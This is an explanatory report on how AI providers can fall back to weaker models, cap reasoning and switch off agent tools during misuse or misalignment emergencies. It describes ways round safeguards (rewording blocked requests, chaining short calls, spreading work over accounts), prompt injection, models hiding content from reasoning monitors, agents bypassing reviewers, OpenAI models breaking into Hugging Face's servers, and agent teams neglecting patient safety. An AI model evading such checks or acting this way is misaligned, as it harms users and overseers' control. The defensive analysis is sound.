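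OpenAI built a similar switch for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers route suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2. Notices about the rerouting appeared first in a test version of one program, and OpenAI planned to add them to its other programs later. Some checks applied to whole accounts, and the owners could regain the stronger model by joining a programme for verified users. OpenAI planned to move mostly to checks on individual requests, which are less likely to penalise a customer's harmless work because of one suspicious prompt.

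Finally, Anthropic charges the customer for the fallback model's answer at that model's rates. If a classifier blocks a request about biology, AI development or the extraction of reasoning before Fable produces any output, the customer also pays for the blocked attempt, but there is no such charge for requests about hacking. Anthropic charges in those three categories to discourage large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards, and says these categories produce few false alarms.

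Switching can add another cost. Providers save the processed form of a long conversation for reuse, but each model needs its own copy, so the new model has to process the conversation again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for the cost of making the second copy. The provider has even more reason to absorb this cost in an emergency switch, because the customer didn't cause it.

### False alarms and misses

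At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests, mostly on science questions, and a rate of 2% in a separate test of professional work. These figures are compatible because a session is different from a test task and the rate depends heavily on what people ask about.

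The provider decides how high a classifier's score must be to block a request. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a false alarm costs $F$, a miss costs $H$, and a request has probability $p$ of being dangerous. Blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $pH$. The provider should therefore block it when

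$$p > \frac{F}{F+H}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Most of the requests it blocks could then be harmless, even if the classifier estimates every probability correctly. A fallback model reduces the harm of a false alarm, $F$, because a user who gets a weaker answer loses less than one who gets no answer. This also lowers the threshold for blocking. Anthropic relied on a fallback when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a better classifier.

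In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier that triggers biology fallbacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. This can reduce false alarms without necessarily letting more danger through, whereas raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased misses. Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, the band of almost certainly harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

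A month earlier, in July, Anthropic had instead tightened its safeguards against hacking. The new classifier it introduced when it brought Fable 5 back flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

A miss rate for single requests understates the danger from a persistent attacker, who can reword a blocked request and try again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, analyse a safety check that wrongly accepts each dangerous proposal with probability $\alpha$. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ dangerous proposals gets through is

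$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

If the miss rate is 5% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Errors on rewordings of the same request are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance may grow more slowly. Anthropic's API can limit some of these retries. After a fallback, it sends later requests in the same conversation that include a fallback setting straight to the fallback model for about an hour. However, it does this to save money on attempts that would probably fail, and does not guarantee it.

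Another result in the same paper applies when safe and dangerous cases look alike. Let $\delta$ measure how different the evidence from the two cases is, from 0 if it is identical to 1 if nobody could confuse them. Let $\alpha$ now be the check's risk of accepting something dangerous and $\beta$ the rate at which it fails to allow a useful action in the safe case. Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta \ge 1$$

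If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the provider tolerates a 5% risk of a miss, the check must withhold useful actions at least 85% of the time. This is a serious problem for per-request fallback when the threat is misalignment, because a model's sabotage may look almost the same as its honest work. The check would then have to send most requests to the fallback model, so the provider might as well move all of them.

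### Switching all traffic

Some companies had to move users to a weaker model when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. The workspace software company Notion disabled Fable 5 and moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to a copy of its status page in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The incident lasted almost 19 days. Cosmic, which runs AI agents for its customers, also moved all agents using Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. Cosmic reports no downtime, though it had an interest in describing a smooth switch. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned, until somebody switched them back by hand.

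These companies did the routing themselves. Anthropic's per-request fallback could not have done it, because only a classifier refusal triggers it. If the model is overloaded or fails, the customer's software receives an error. A degraded safe mode would need a separate rule in the provider's router that sends every request for the suspect model to the fallback model.

The fallback model can fail too. Anthropic's *Opus 4.8 errors* (2026) recorded about an hour of problems with that model in the company's apps and API on 20 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The status report gives no cause, so the extra traffic may not have been responsible. Two older models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, had reached their retirement date five days earlier. A Claude Marketplaces newsletter (2026) warned that requests to them would then return errors, with no automatic fallback.

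### Preserving retired models

A provider can't fall back to a model it has deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this more than he had seen from any other AI lab.

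To run an old model in an emergency, the provider needs its weights, working code to run them, hardware that the code supports, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numerical units the model processes. The provider would have to keep updating that code as its other software and chips changed. Anthropic's commitment would let it bring an old model back eventually, but does not cover having one ready within hours.

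Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in line with their number. It has made an exception for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic formally retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app, and through the API on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character and its popularity with users, and has not promised to do the same for other models. Still, the case shows that a provider can keep a nearly two-year-old model running after retirement. A degraded safe mode might need only one or two such models, so the cost of keeping a whole catalogue is a weak objection to it.

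A provider can preserve its fallback model without promising to keep the weights of every model it withdraws. If a suspect model is dangerous enough, keeping its weights may be reckless, because somebody could steal them.

### Spare computing capacity

Even if the fallback model is ready, the provider needs enough servers to run it for the extra users. Suppose that at the busiest time of day the suspect model occupies 60% of a provider's servers, the fallback 15% and other models 15%. The remaining 10% are idle but already loaded with the fallback. The provider can estimate how much computing the displaced work would need by comparing the cost of the two models on the same tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. If cost is proportional to computing, Opus 4.8 as the fallback needs about 65% (1.80/2.75) as much computing per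 task as Fable 5, the suspect model.

The displaced work would then need 39% of all servers (0.60 × 0.65), on top of the 15% that the fallback's existing customers already use. At the moment of the switch, only 25% of the servers are running the fallback, so the share of its total workload that it can handle is

$$\frac{0.15+0.10}{0.15+0.39} \approx 0.46$$

More than half of the work would have to wait or fail until the provider loaded the fallback onto servers that had been running the suspect model. The provider would need to convert another 29% of all its servers, or about half of those the suspect model had used, which would take about an hour if it could convert 0.5% of the total each minute. After that, the displaced work could take 78% more computing than expected before it filled all the idle and converted servers. It might take more because a weaker model perhaps needs more attempts.

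The result depends on the pair of models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives costs of $2.37 and $1.10 per task with both models at low effort. At that ratio, the provider could handle 58% of the work immediately. Prices include profit and are only a rough guide to computing needs, so a provider should use its own measurements.

Conversion may not be possible if investigators want the suspect model's servers left untouched as evidence. The idle 10% could then carry only about a quarter of the displaced work, so the provider should decide beforehand which customers to serve. Giving hospitals priority would not leave them with a misaligned model, because they too would receive the fallback.

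### Incompatible prompts and unfinished tasks

Some work will be too long for the fallback model, and adding servers won't help. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and older models often have smaller ones. Suppose a legal team has built up a conversation of 600,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the fallback can take 200,000. The software has to drop or summarise two thirds of the conversation. Dropping the oldest part might remove the team's original instructions. The suspect model should not write the summary, since it could leave out or distort information. It would be safer to keep the instructions and original documents and have the fallback work through the documents in pieces.

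Developers also tailor applications to one model's habits. Opus 5 checks its own work more readily than earlier models, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that instructions to verify results, written for those earlier models, make Opus 5 check too much. If a developer removes the instructions, an older fallback model may check too little. Customers should therefore keep a separate, tested prompt for the fallback. Anthropic's API lets a fallback have its own settings, such as maximum length, but the provider can't rewrite each customer's instructions well during an emergency.

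Tasks in progress are the most dangerous to move. An agent may have paid a supplier but not recorded the payment before the switch, and its replacement could pay again. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) recommends several protections, which must be in place beforehand. Tools should accept instructions only in a fixed format, so that the software can reject malformed ones from an unfamiliar model. Each action should carry a unique key so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore duplicates. Where possible, related steps should either all take effect or all be undone. If a check fails, the system should stop acting and alert a person.

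In Anthropic's fallback, the new model continues the old one's partial response, so completed calls to tools on Anthropic's servers do not run again. A provider that distrusts the old model may not want to reuse its response, but discarding everything it wrote also discards the record of what it did. The provider can get that record from the tools instead. For example, a bank's log of completed payments is better evidence than the old model's account of them, and the fallback can start from that log without reading anything the old model wrote.

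## Capping how long models may reason

A provider can shorten a model's reasoning from the next request onward by changing a setting, whereas loading a fallback model onto enough servers may take an hour. A strict limit on reasoning can cut a strong model's score on the hardest programming problems by more than half, but it has almost no effect on many other tasks.

### Why longer reasoning helps

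Most language models do about the same amount of computation for each token they produce, so a model that must answer at once can do very little computation on the problem. Writing out steps lets it do more and store intermediate results to reread, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

*Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) tested this with logic puzzles, including some based on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Reasoning models stayed almost perfect as the puzzles grew. Ordinary models did worse on the larger XOR puzzles. When the researchers made them answer directly, their accuracy fell almost immediately towards chance, or to zero.

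OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Snell and colleagues, in the same year, with a simple approximate relation between the length of a model's reasoning and its score:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task, and $b$ is the number of points the model gains when its budget grows tenfold. Suppose $a$ is −20 and $b$ is 20. With 100,000 tokens the model scores 80%, because the logarithm of 100,000 is 5. If the provider cuts the budget to 10,000 tokens, the score falls to 60%, and at 1,000 tokens it falls to 40%. Halving the budget lowers the score by only about 6 points, so a provider that wants to remove much of the model's ability has to cut the budget by far more than half.

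The relation holds only over a middle range of compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute and then level off. They level off early on school-level word problems and much later on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. If the model in the example had levelled off at 60% by 10,000 tokens, the first tenfold cut would not have lowered its score.

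Very long reasoning can even lower a model's score. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Their accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined, so a cap at that level would have served these two models better than a higher one. In what researchers call overthinking, a model that has already found the answer keeps reasoning and may abandon it.

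### Enforcing the limit

The crudest control is a token limit. The provider's software counts tokens as the model produces them and stops the model at a fixed number. If the model is still reasoning at that point, the user gets no answer.

Budget forcing, introduced in 2025 with the model s1-32B, avoids this problem. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning when the limit is reached, so the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. The method can also lengthen reasoning by suppressing the marker when the model tries to stop and adding the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue.

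Customers more often use effort levels, which set roughly how hard the model works. Fable 5 has five, from low to max. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the model always adjusts the depth and length of its reasoning to the prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, calls Anthropic's effort setting coarse and says customers cannot predict exactly when the model will reason.

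An effort level therefore doesn't cap how long a model reasons. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 used about 42,000 tokens per attempt on mathematical olympiad problems, even at low effort. The setting also works only if the model responds to it as its developers intended, which is hard to rely on when the provider suspects misalignment. A ceiling or a forced stop works from outside the model. It should cover the answer as well as the reasoning, since a model can keep working on a problem in its answer.

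### Scores at different effort levels

The steepest published curve for a 2026 model comes from FrontierCode, a programming test from the AI company Cognition. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of open-source projects wrote for the test. A solution scores zero unless it meets every requirement the maintainer would insist on before accepting the code. The 50 hardest tasks form the "Diamond" set. Cognition ran each model five times at every effort level.

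Fable 5's score on Diamond rises from around 11.5% at low effort to roughly 31% at max, according to the newsletter criticalinsights, which took the figures from a widely shared chart. In the text of its launch post, Anthropic says only that Fable 5 beat other leading models "even at medium effort". Its system card gives a score of 29.3% at xhigh, the level below max. That fits well with the chart's figure for max, but the low-effort figure rests on someone's reading of the chart.

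For other models on the same chart, more effort doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5.5 stays at 5% to 6% at every effort level, and Opus 4.8 does slightly worse at max than at xhigh. The effect of effort also varied among later models on a newer version of the test, which used the 100 hardest tasks. As of October 2026, LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed medium as the effort level with the best published score for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but max for GPT-6 Astra. Limiting Opus 5.5 to medium effort would therefore not have lowered its score on this test.

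Raising the effort level barely improved Mythos 5's score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at medium, high and xhigh, although it used more than twice as many tokens at xhigh as at low. In 240 attempts, only one proof lost marks from more than one judge. Effort also made little difference in *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information. GPT-5.6 Terra scored one point lower at high effort than at the lower setting, a difference that could be chance. But it used only 12% more tokens at high effort, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a severe cap.

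| Model | Test | Change in effort | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | FrontierCode Diamond | Low to max | About 11.5% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | FrontierCode Diamond | Lowest to highest | 5–6% throughout |
| Mythos 5 | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | Low to xhigh | 98.3% to 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | *InfoOrgBench* | Raised to high | Down 1 point |

A cap on reasoning lowers scores most on tasks that a model can do only with a lot of reasoning, such as hard programming for Fable 5. It has little effect on tasks that are easy for the model, such as the olympiad for Mythos 5, or on tasks that are far too hard for it, where scores are already low. Simple recall and short summaries should also barely change.

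A cap is most useful to a provider when dangerous work needs more reasoning than useful work. If planning a long cyberattack takes 200,000 tokens and most customers' questions take 2,000, a cap between the two could stop the attack without affecting most customers. The exploit in the Amazon report did not need such long reasoning, since even small, cheap models could produce it. A provider can find out how much reasoning each kind of work needs only by measuring both at several budgets. Epoch AI's data on CursorBench, a test of coding agents, show one way to record the results, with the score, cost, tokens and number of steps for most models at each effort level.

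### A cap compared with a fallback model

On FrontierCode Diamond, Fable 5 at low effort scores slightly below Opus 4.8's best score of 13.4%. On these tasks, capping Fable 5 at low effort would therefore reduce ability about as much as replacing it with Opus 4.8.

The cap is much easier to apply. It needs no second model or extra servers, and it frees some capacity because each answer takes less computing. Customers' prompts keep working, and the model can still read documents that would be too long for an older one.

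But a cap keeps the same weights in service, so if Fable 5 were misaligned, a capped Fable 5 would be too. It would have less room to plan, but a harmful act may not need much planning, since an agent can delete a backup with one command. A cap also leaves the model's knowledge intact, so it would have been a poor remedy for the imaginary Company C, whose model gave out information about a dangerous virus.

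Weakening a model in place can also have side effects. Anthropic's hidden safeguard against some AI development work altered the model's behaviour while it ran, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. A reasoning cap is a simpler change, but the provider should still test it on real work beforehand.

In a misuse emergency, a provider could cap the suspect model's reasoning for the hour it takes to load a weaker fallback model, and may then need to cap the fallback too. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a smaller model given more computation at the time of use can match a larger one on hard questions, so an attacker could recover some of the lost ability by letting the fallback reason for longer. When the threat is misalignment and the provider trusts the fallback more than the suspect model, a tight cap on the fallback is usually a mistake, because long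 reasoning makes a small model easier to monitor.

### Getting round a cap with many short calls

A limit on reasoning per call does not limit the total, because a user can make more calls. They can split a problem into parts, ask for the first part, and paste the result into the next request. Agents do this automatically, since they call the model again after every action. An agent that takes 500 steps with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each uses a million tokens on one task.

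In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, dividing a token allowance among ten agents did not weaken the system. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, a team of ten agents limited to 1 million tokens each scored 4.2 percentage points higher than a single agent limited to 10 million, and was 2.7 times as fast. These limits covered all the text that the agents read and wrote, so they were looser than a cap on reasoning would be.

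Users can also repeat a short call and keep the best result. The odds improve with each try, as they do for an attacker who keeps rewording a blocked request. Suppose Fable 5 at low effort had an 11.5% chance of solving every FrontierCode task. At least one of three independent attempts would then succeed 31% of the time, about the same as its reported score at max effort:

$$1-(1-0.115)^3 \approx 0.31$$

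The real gain from repeated runs would be smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks each time. The user must also be able to recognise the right answer. In *InfoOrgBench*, combining three runs by consensus or majority vote barely improved GPT-5.6 Terra's score, while choosing the best run using the reference answers added 4.5 points. Most users have no reference answers, but a hacker can check a result just as well by testing whether the exploit works. Repetition is therefore most useful for some of the misuse that a cap is meant to prevent.

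A provider can limit the total tokens for each task and each account. This would stop a single user from chaining calls indefinitely, but an attacker could spread the work over several accounts. The limits would also restrict honest customers with large jobs.

### Models that need less text

A cap relies on difficult work taking a lot of text, which is becoming less true. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved quite hard mathematics problems without written steps. The logarithmic relation breaks down as the budget approaches zero. It predicts that the score will keep falling, but a cap cannot push a real model's score below what it can reach without written reasoning.

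Newer models also get more out of each token. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks with a third of the tokens. If a job takes Sol 60,000 tokens and Astra 20,000, a ceiling of 20,000 stops Sol a third of the way through but lets Astra finish. A fixed ceiling will therefore restrict each new model less, so a provider has to measure how performance varies with token use again whenever it releases a model.

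### Less for overseers to read

A cap leaves monitors less written reasoning to examine. It could also make concealment easier, because a model under a tight cap would never have to keep it up over a long stretch of reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI told recent models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, they did so better than earlier models but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

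How much overseers' view of a model's reasoning suffers may depend on how the provider shortens that reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open-weight models to reason briefly. They added biasing hints to the models' prompts, such as a claim that most of a doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning tried to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. It mostly did as well as it had before the training, because a single sentence can be enough to reveal such an influence. It did worse in some cases where training had drastically shortened the reasoning.

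The researchers also tested whether the reasoning helped another model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. After training, it helped significantly less in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method, mainly because the models had become less consistent. One model had originally based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on patients' glucose levels. After training, its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its predictions no longer reliably followed glucose levels. Reading that reasoning would have misled an overseer about what the model would predict for the next patient.

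These were small models, and the monitor was checking for bias, which is easier to mention in passing than a plan for sabotage. The models had also learned to be brief, which shaped what they left out, whereas a forced stop removes whatever would have come last, which may be the step that decided the answer. A provider that expects to need short reasoning for days would probably do better to train a version of the model in advance that reasons briefly, and to check that its answers still follow from its reasoning.

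## Switching off agentic functions

Even under a tight reasoning cap, a model can delete a backup if the software around it will run the command. To prevent this, the provider has to remove the model's tools. Removing them doesn't require changing the model, so customers can still ask questions and get answers, and it works on both suspect and fallback models.

### Which functions to switch off first

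Providers need an inventory of their agents' tools before an emergency. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) recommends listing every tool and service an agent can use, along with the risks of each. Its example is a healthcare agent that has access to patient records and might leak identifiable details in a summary. A provider could keep a similar list for its own products and add what customers would lose if each function were switched off.

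The table lists the functions in one reasonable order for switching them off. Connectors are links to outside services such as email, calendars and company databases. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs.

| Function | Main danger | What customers lose | Setting in a degraded safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that start other agents | Harm multiplies faster than people can follow | Speed on large jobs | Off |
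| Scheduled tasks | The agent acts when nobody is watching | Routine reports and orders | Off; users start tasks by hand |
| Writing through connectors | Wrong payments, messages and deletions | Much office automation | Off, or human sign-off for essential services |
| Code execution | Programs can attack other systems | Programming and data analysis | Off, then back in a sandbox with no network |
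| Live browsing | Requests leak data; pages contain hidden instructions | Current information | Stored copies of pages only |
| Persistent memory | A suspect model's notes reach later conversations | Personal context | No new entries; hide the suspect model's |
| Reading through connectors | Private data reaches the model | Answers about the customer's own files | On for trusted sources |

Customers can do without the first two functions most easily. A pharmacist whose software no longer reorders stock overnight can place the order in the morning. Code execution is probably the most dangerous tool, because a program with a network connection can fetch pages and send messages by itself, so disabling the browser achieves little if that connection stays open. When the threat is misalignment, a provider would do best to switch off the first four functions together, and their order then mainly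 helps it decide what to restore.

Some functions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can read private email can't leak it without a way to contact the outside world, and an agent that can browse the web has little to leak if it has no access to private data. The provider may therefore be able to leave one of the two functions on, depending on the customer's work.

### Teams of agents

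Agents that start other agents are first in the table partly because a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) reports this problem in tests covering 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) investigates the cause. In one experiment, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders running the same model.

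With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A provider can't predict how a fallback model will behave in a team from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

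Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the finished software, or to fix it when they saw that it would miss sick patients. Across the models, the gap was about 24 points, but it shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation was weaker for the news task, where it consistently held for only one model.

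Group chats and peer review among the agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. A provider that must keep a team running for an essential service could require both. But all the agents in the study were cooperative Claude models. If the model were misaligned, the safety lead would have the same fault as its teammates, so the provider should switch the team off.

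### How a feature flag works

A feature flag is a setting that running software checks to decide whether to offer a function. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, describes flags as a way to modify a system's behaviour without changing its code. A kill switch is a flag for emergencies. Runespoor Engineering's *Feature Flags* notes that some systems keep a few kill switches for years so that operators can turn off non-vital functions when load is unusually heavy.

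Suppose a provider controls code execution with a flag kept in a central store, such as a file, a database or a configuration system spread over many machines. Each server that runs tools keeps a copy of the flag and checks it when the model's output contains a command. The server runs the command if the flag is on, and otherwise returns a message that the tool is unavailable. In an emergency, an operator turns the flag off in the store, and the servers pick up the change. The model has no part in the check, so the switch does not depend on its cooperation, but this protection fails if an agent can write to the store.

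The server should check the flag before every command. If it checks only when a conversation begins, a long task could continue for hours after the operator switches the function off. Even with a check before every command, an agent that acts every five seconds could take up to 12 more actions if servers fetch new settings once a minute.

A missed server is worse. Suppose the change reaches seven of eight servers, and each command goes to one of the eight at random. The chance that at least one of an agent's next 20 commands still runs is

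$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{20} \approx 0.93$$

The operator therefore needs confirmation from every server, and a way to disconnect any that does not reply.

If a server can't reach the store, it must use its last saved copy of the setting or a built-in default. For agentic functions, the default should be off, and a saved "on" should expire after a few minutes unless the store renews it. Otherwise, a network fault just before the emergency could leave agentic functions running on servers that the operator can't reach. The drawback is that a failure of the store would disable agentic functions for every customer.

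After outages in 2025, Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, made the opposite choice for some of their checks and planned to let requests through when a check fails. Engineers call this failing open. It is sensible if the main danger is that websites go offline, but not if an agent might send money to the wrong person. If the flag store fails, an AI provider can let the model keep answering questions but stop its tools.

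### When switches fail

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because it had reused a software flag. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, traces the loss to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, engineers moved the code that detected when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012, they reused Power Peg's old flag for a new trading programme and installed new code to match, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The flag activated Power Peg on that server, which sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders.

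Knight made things worse when it tried to fix the problem. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but customers' orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. An AI provider that reinstalls older software along with an older model could similarly bring back an agentic function that nobody has tested for years. Providers should never reuse a flag's name, and should delete old functions instead of leaving them switched off indefinitely.

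Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began with a function that had no feature flag. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's account of the outage. Two weeks earlier, Google had added the function to the software that checks every request to its cloud services. The function could not handle blank fields, so when a policy containing them spread around the world within seconds, the software crashed repeatedly. With a flag, Google could have turned the function on region by region, starting with its internal projects, and caught the fault early.

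The function had a "red button", an emergency control to disable it. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, but the button was not ready until about 25 minutes after the crashes began, and it did not reach every region until about 40 minutes after they began. In one large region, recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded a database. Google's first public report came about an hour late because its status page was also down. A provider leaving a degraded safe mode could cause a similar overload if it restored every agent at once.

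On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed security hole and used the switch to turn off an internal testing tool that was hindering this work. They followed the standard procedure, which had worked several times before. But nobody had ever used the kill switch on that type of rule, and doing so triggered a programming error that had been there for years. The change reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that websites accounting for 28% of its web traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

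Cloudflare's remedy is to roll out such changes gradually and check for errors along the way. An AI provider can't easily do that in an emergency, because a slow rollout gives a misaligned agent more time to act. But it can regularly switch off each function for a small share of customers beforehand, to find faults like Cloudflare's, and then limit fast rollouts to settings it has already tried.

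Operators can also switch off the wrong thing without noticing. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes an 8-hour, 42-minute disruption that began when a configuration change disabled a flag by mistake. Reversing the change took 26 minutes, but Google did not start until more than six hours after its engineers received the first alert. A log of every flag change, visible to all of the provider's engineers, would help them find such mistakes sooner.

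Changes to safety filters need the same care. For almost two hours in February 2026, a configuration change to the filter for all of Google's Gemini models disrupted the service that businesses use to reach them, according to Google Cloud (2026). A provider that makes its filters stricter and disables its tools at the same time may struggle to tell which change broke the service.

### Running tasks and read-only access

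A flag blocks an agent's next command, but an earlier command may still be doing harm. A program the agent launched an hour ago can keep running, and a timer it set on a customer's server will still go off. So the provider also has to stop programs in its sandboxes, cancel stored schedules and revoke the digital keys that let agents into other services. The provider can't cancel a timer on a customer's server, so it should send the customer a list of what the agent did there.

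Some customers will find a sudden stop harder to handle than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains what may happen when the company's misalignment monitor pauses a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For API customers, the task stops, so their own software has to handle the half-finished work.

An agent may also try to bypass a switch. OpenAI tested what its models do after an automatic reviewer refuses an action. A model passed if it stopped or found a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer in these tests, and OpenAI found it consistently more likely to respect such restrictions than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model may be more inclined to bypass switches, so a provider that falls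 back to one may need stronger switches.

Read-only access is a useful middle setting. Khan and colleagues would let their healthcare agent read patient records but not alter them or issue prescriptions. The agent could still summarise a patient's history before an appointment. However, reading a web page can leak information, because software has to send a request to the site's owner, and an attacker could trick the agent into putting a patient's name in the address. Read-only browsing is safe from this only if no request leaves the provider's network.

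### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT already has a setting that works this way, called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI introduced it for business plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI designed it to stop prompt injection attacks from stealing data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the restrictions are deterministic, meaning they don't depend on a model's judgement about whether a request looks dangerous.

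The mode disables Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on the web, and Deep Research, which compiles long reports. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and blocks network access for code written in its Canvas editor. Users can still upload files and generate images. So a large consumer service can lose most of its network access and remain useful for ordinary questions.

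Lockdown Mode would have several gaps as a degraded safe mode. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that the feature leaves memory unchanged and does not affect network access in Codex. Users can turn it off for a single chat. On plans with a workspace administrator, it does not automatically disable every connected app, and the administrator decides which actions to allow. These choices are reasonable when the user is at risk from an outside attacker. In a misalignment emergency, the provider would have to close all of these gaps and stop users from turning the mode off.

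In its advice to administrators, OpenAI treats reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, which matches the order in the table. It recommends against writing wherever an outsider might see the result. Even a harmless-looking calendar entry can leak a secret if an attacker can read the calendar.

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI switched off agentic functions on a large scale in its own research, rather than in its products. After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, it paused runs of its most advanced models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI restored a more limited and secure path for executing code "fairly quickly", then examined each workload to decide whether it could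 resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes first.

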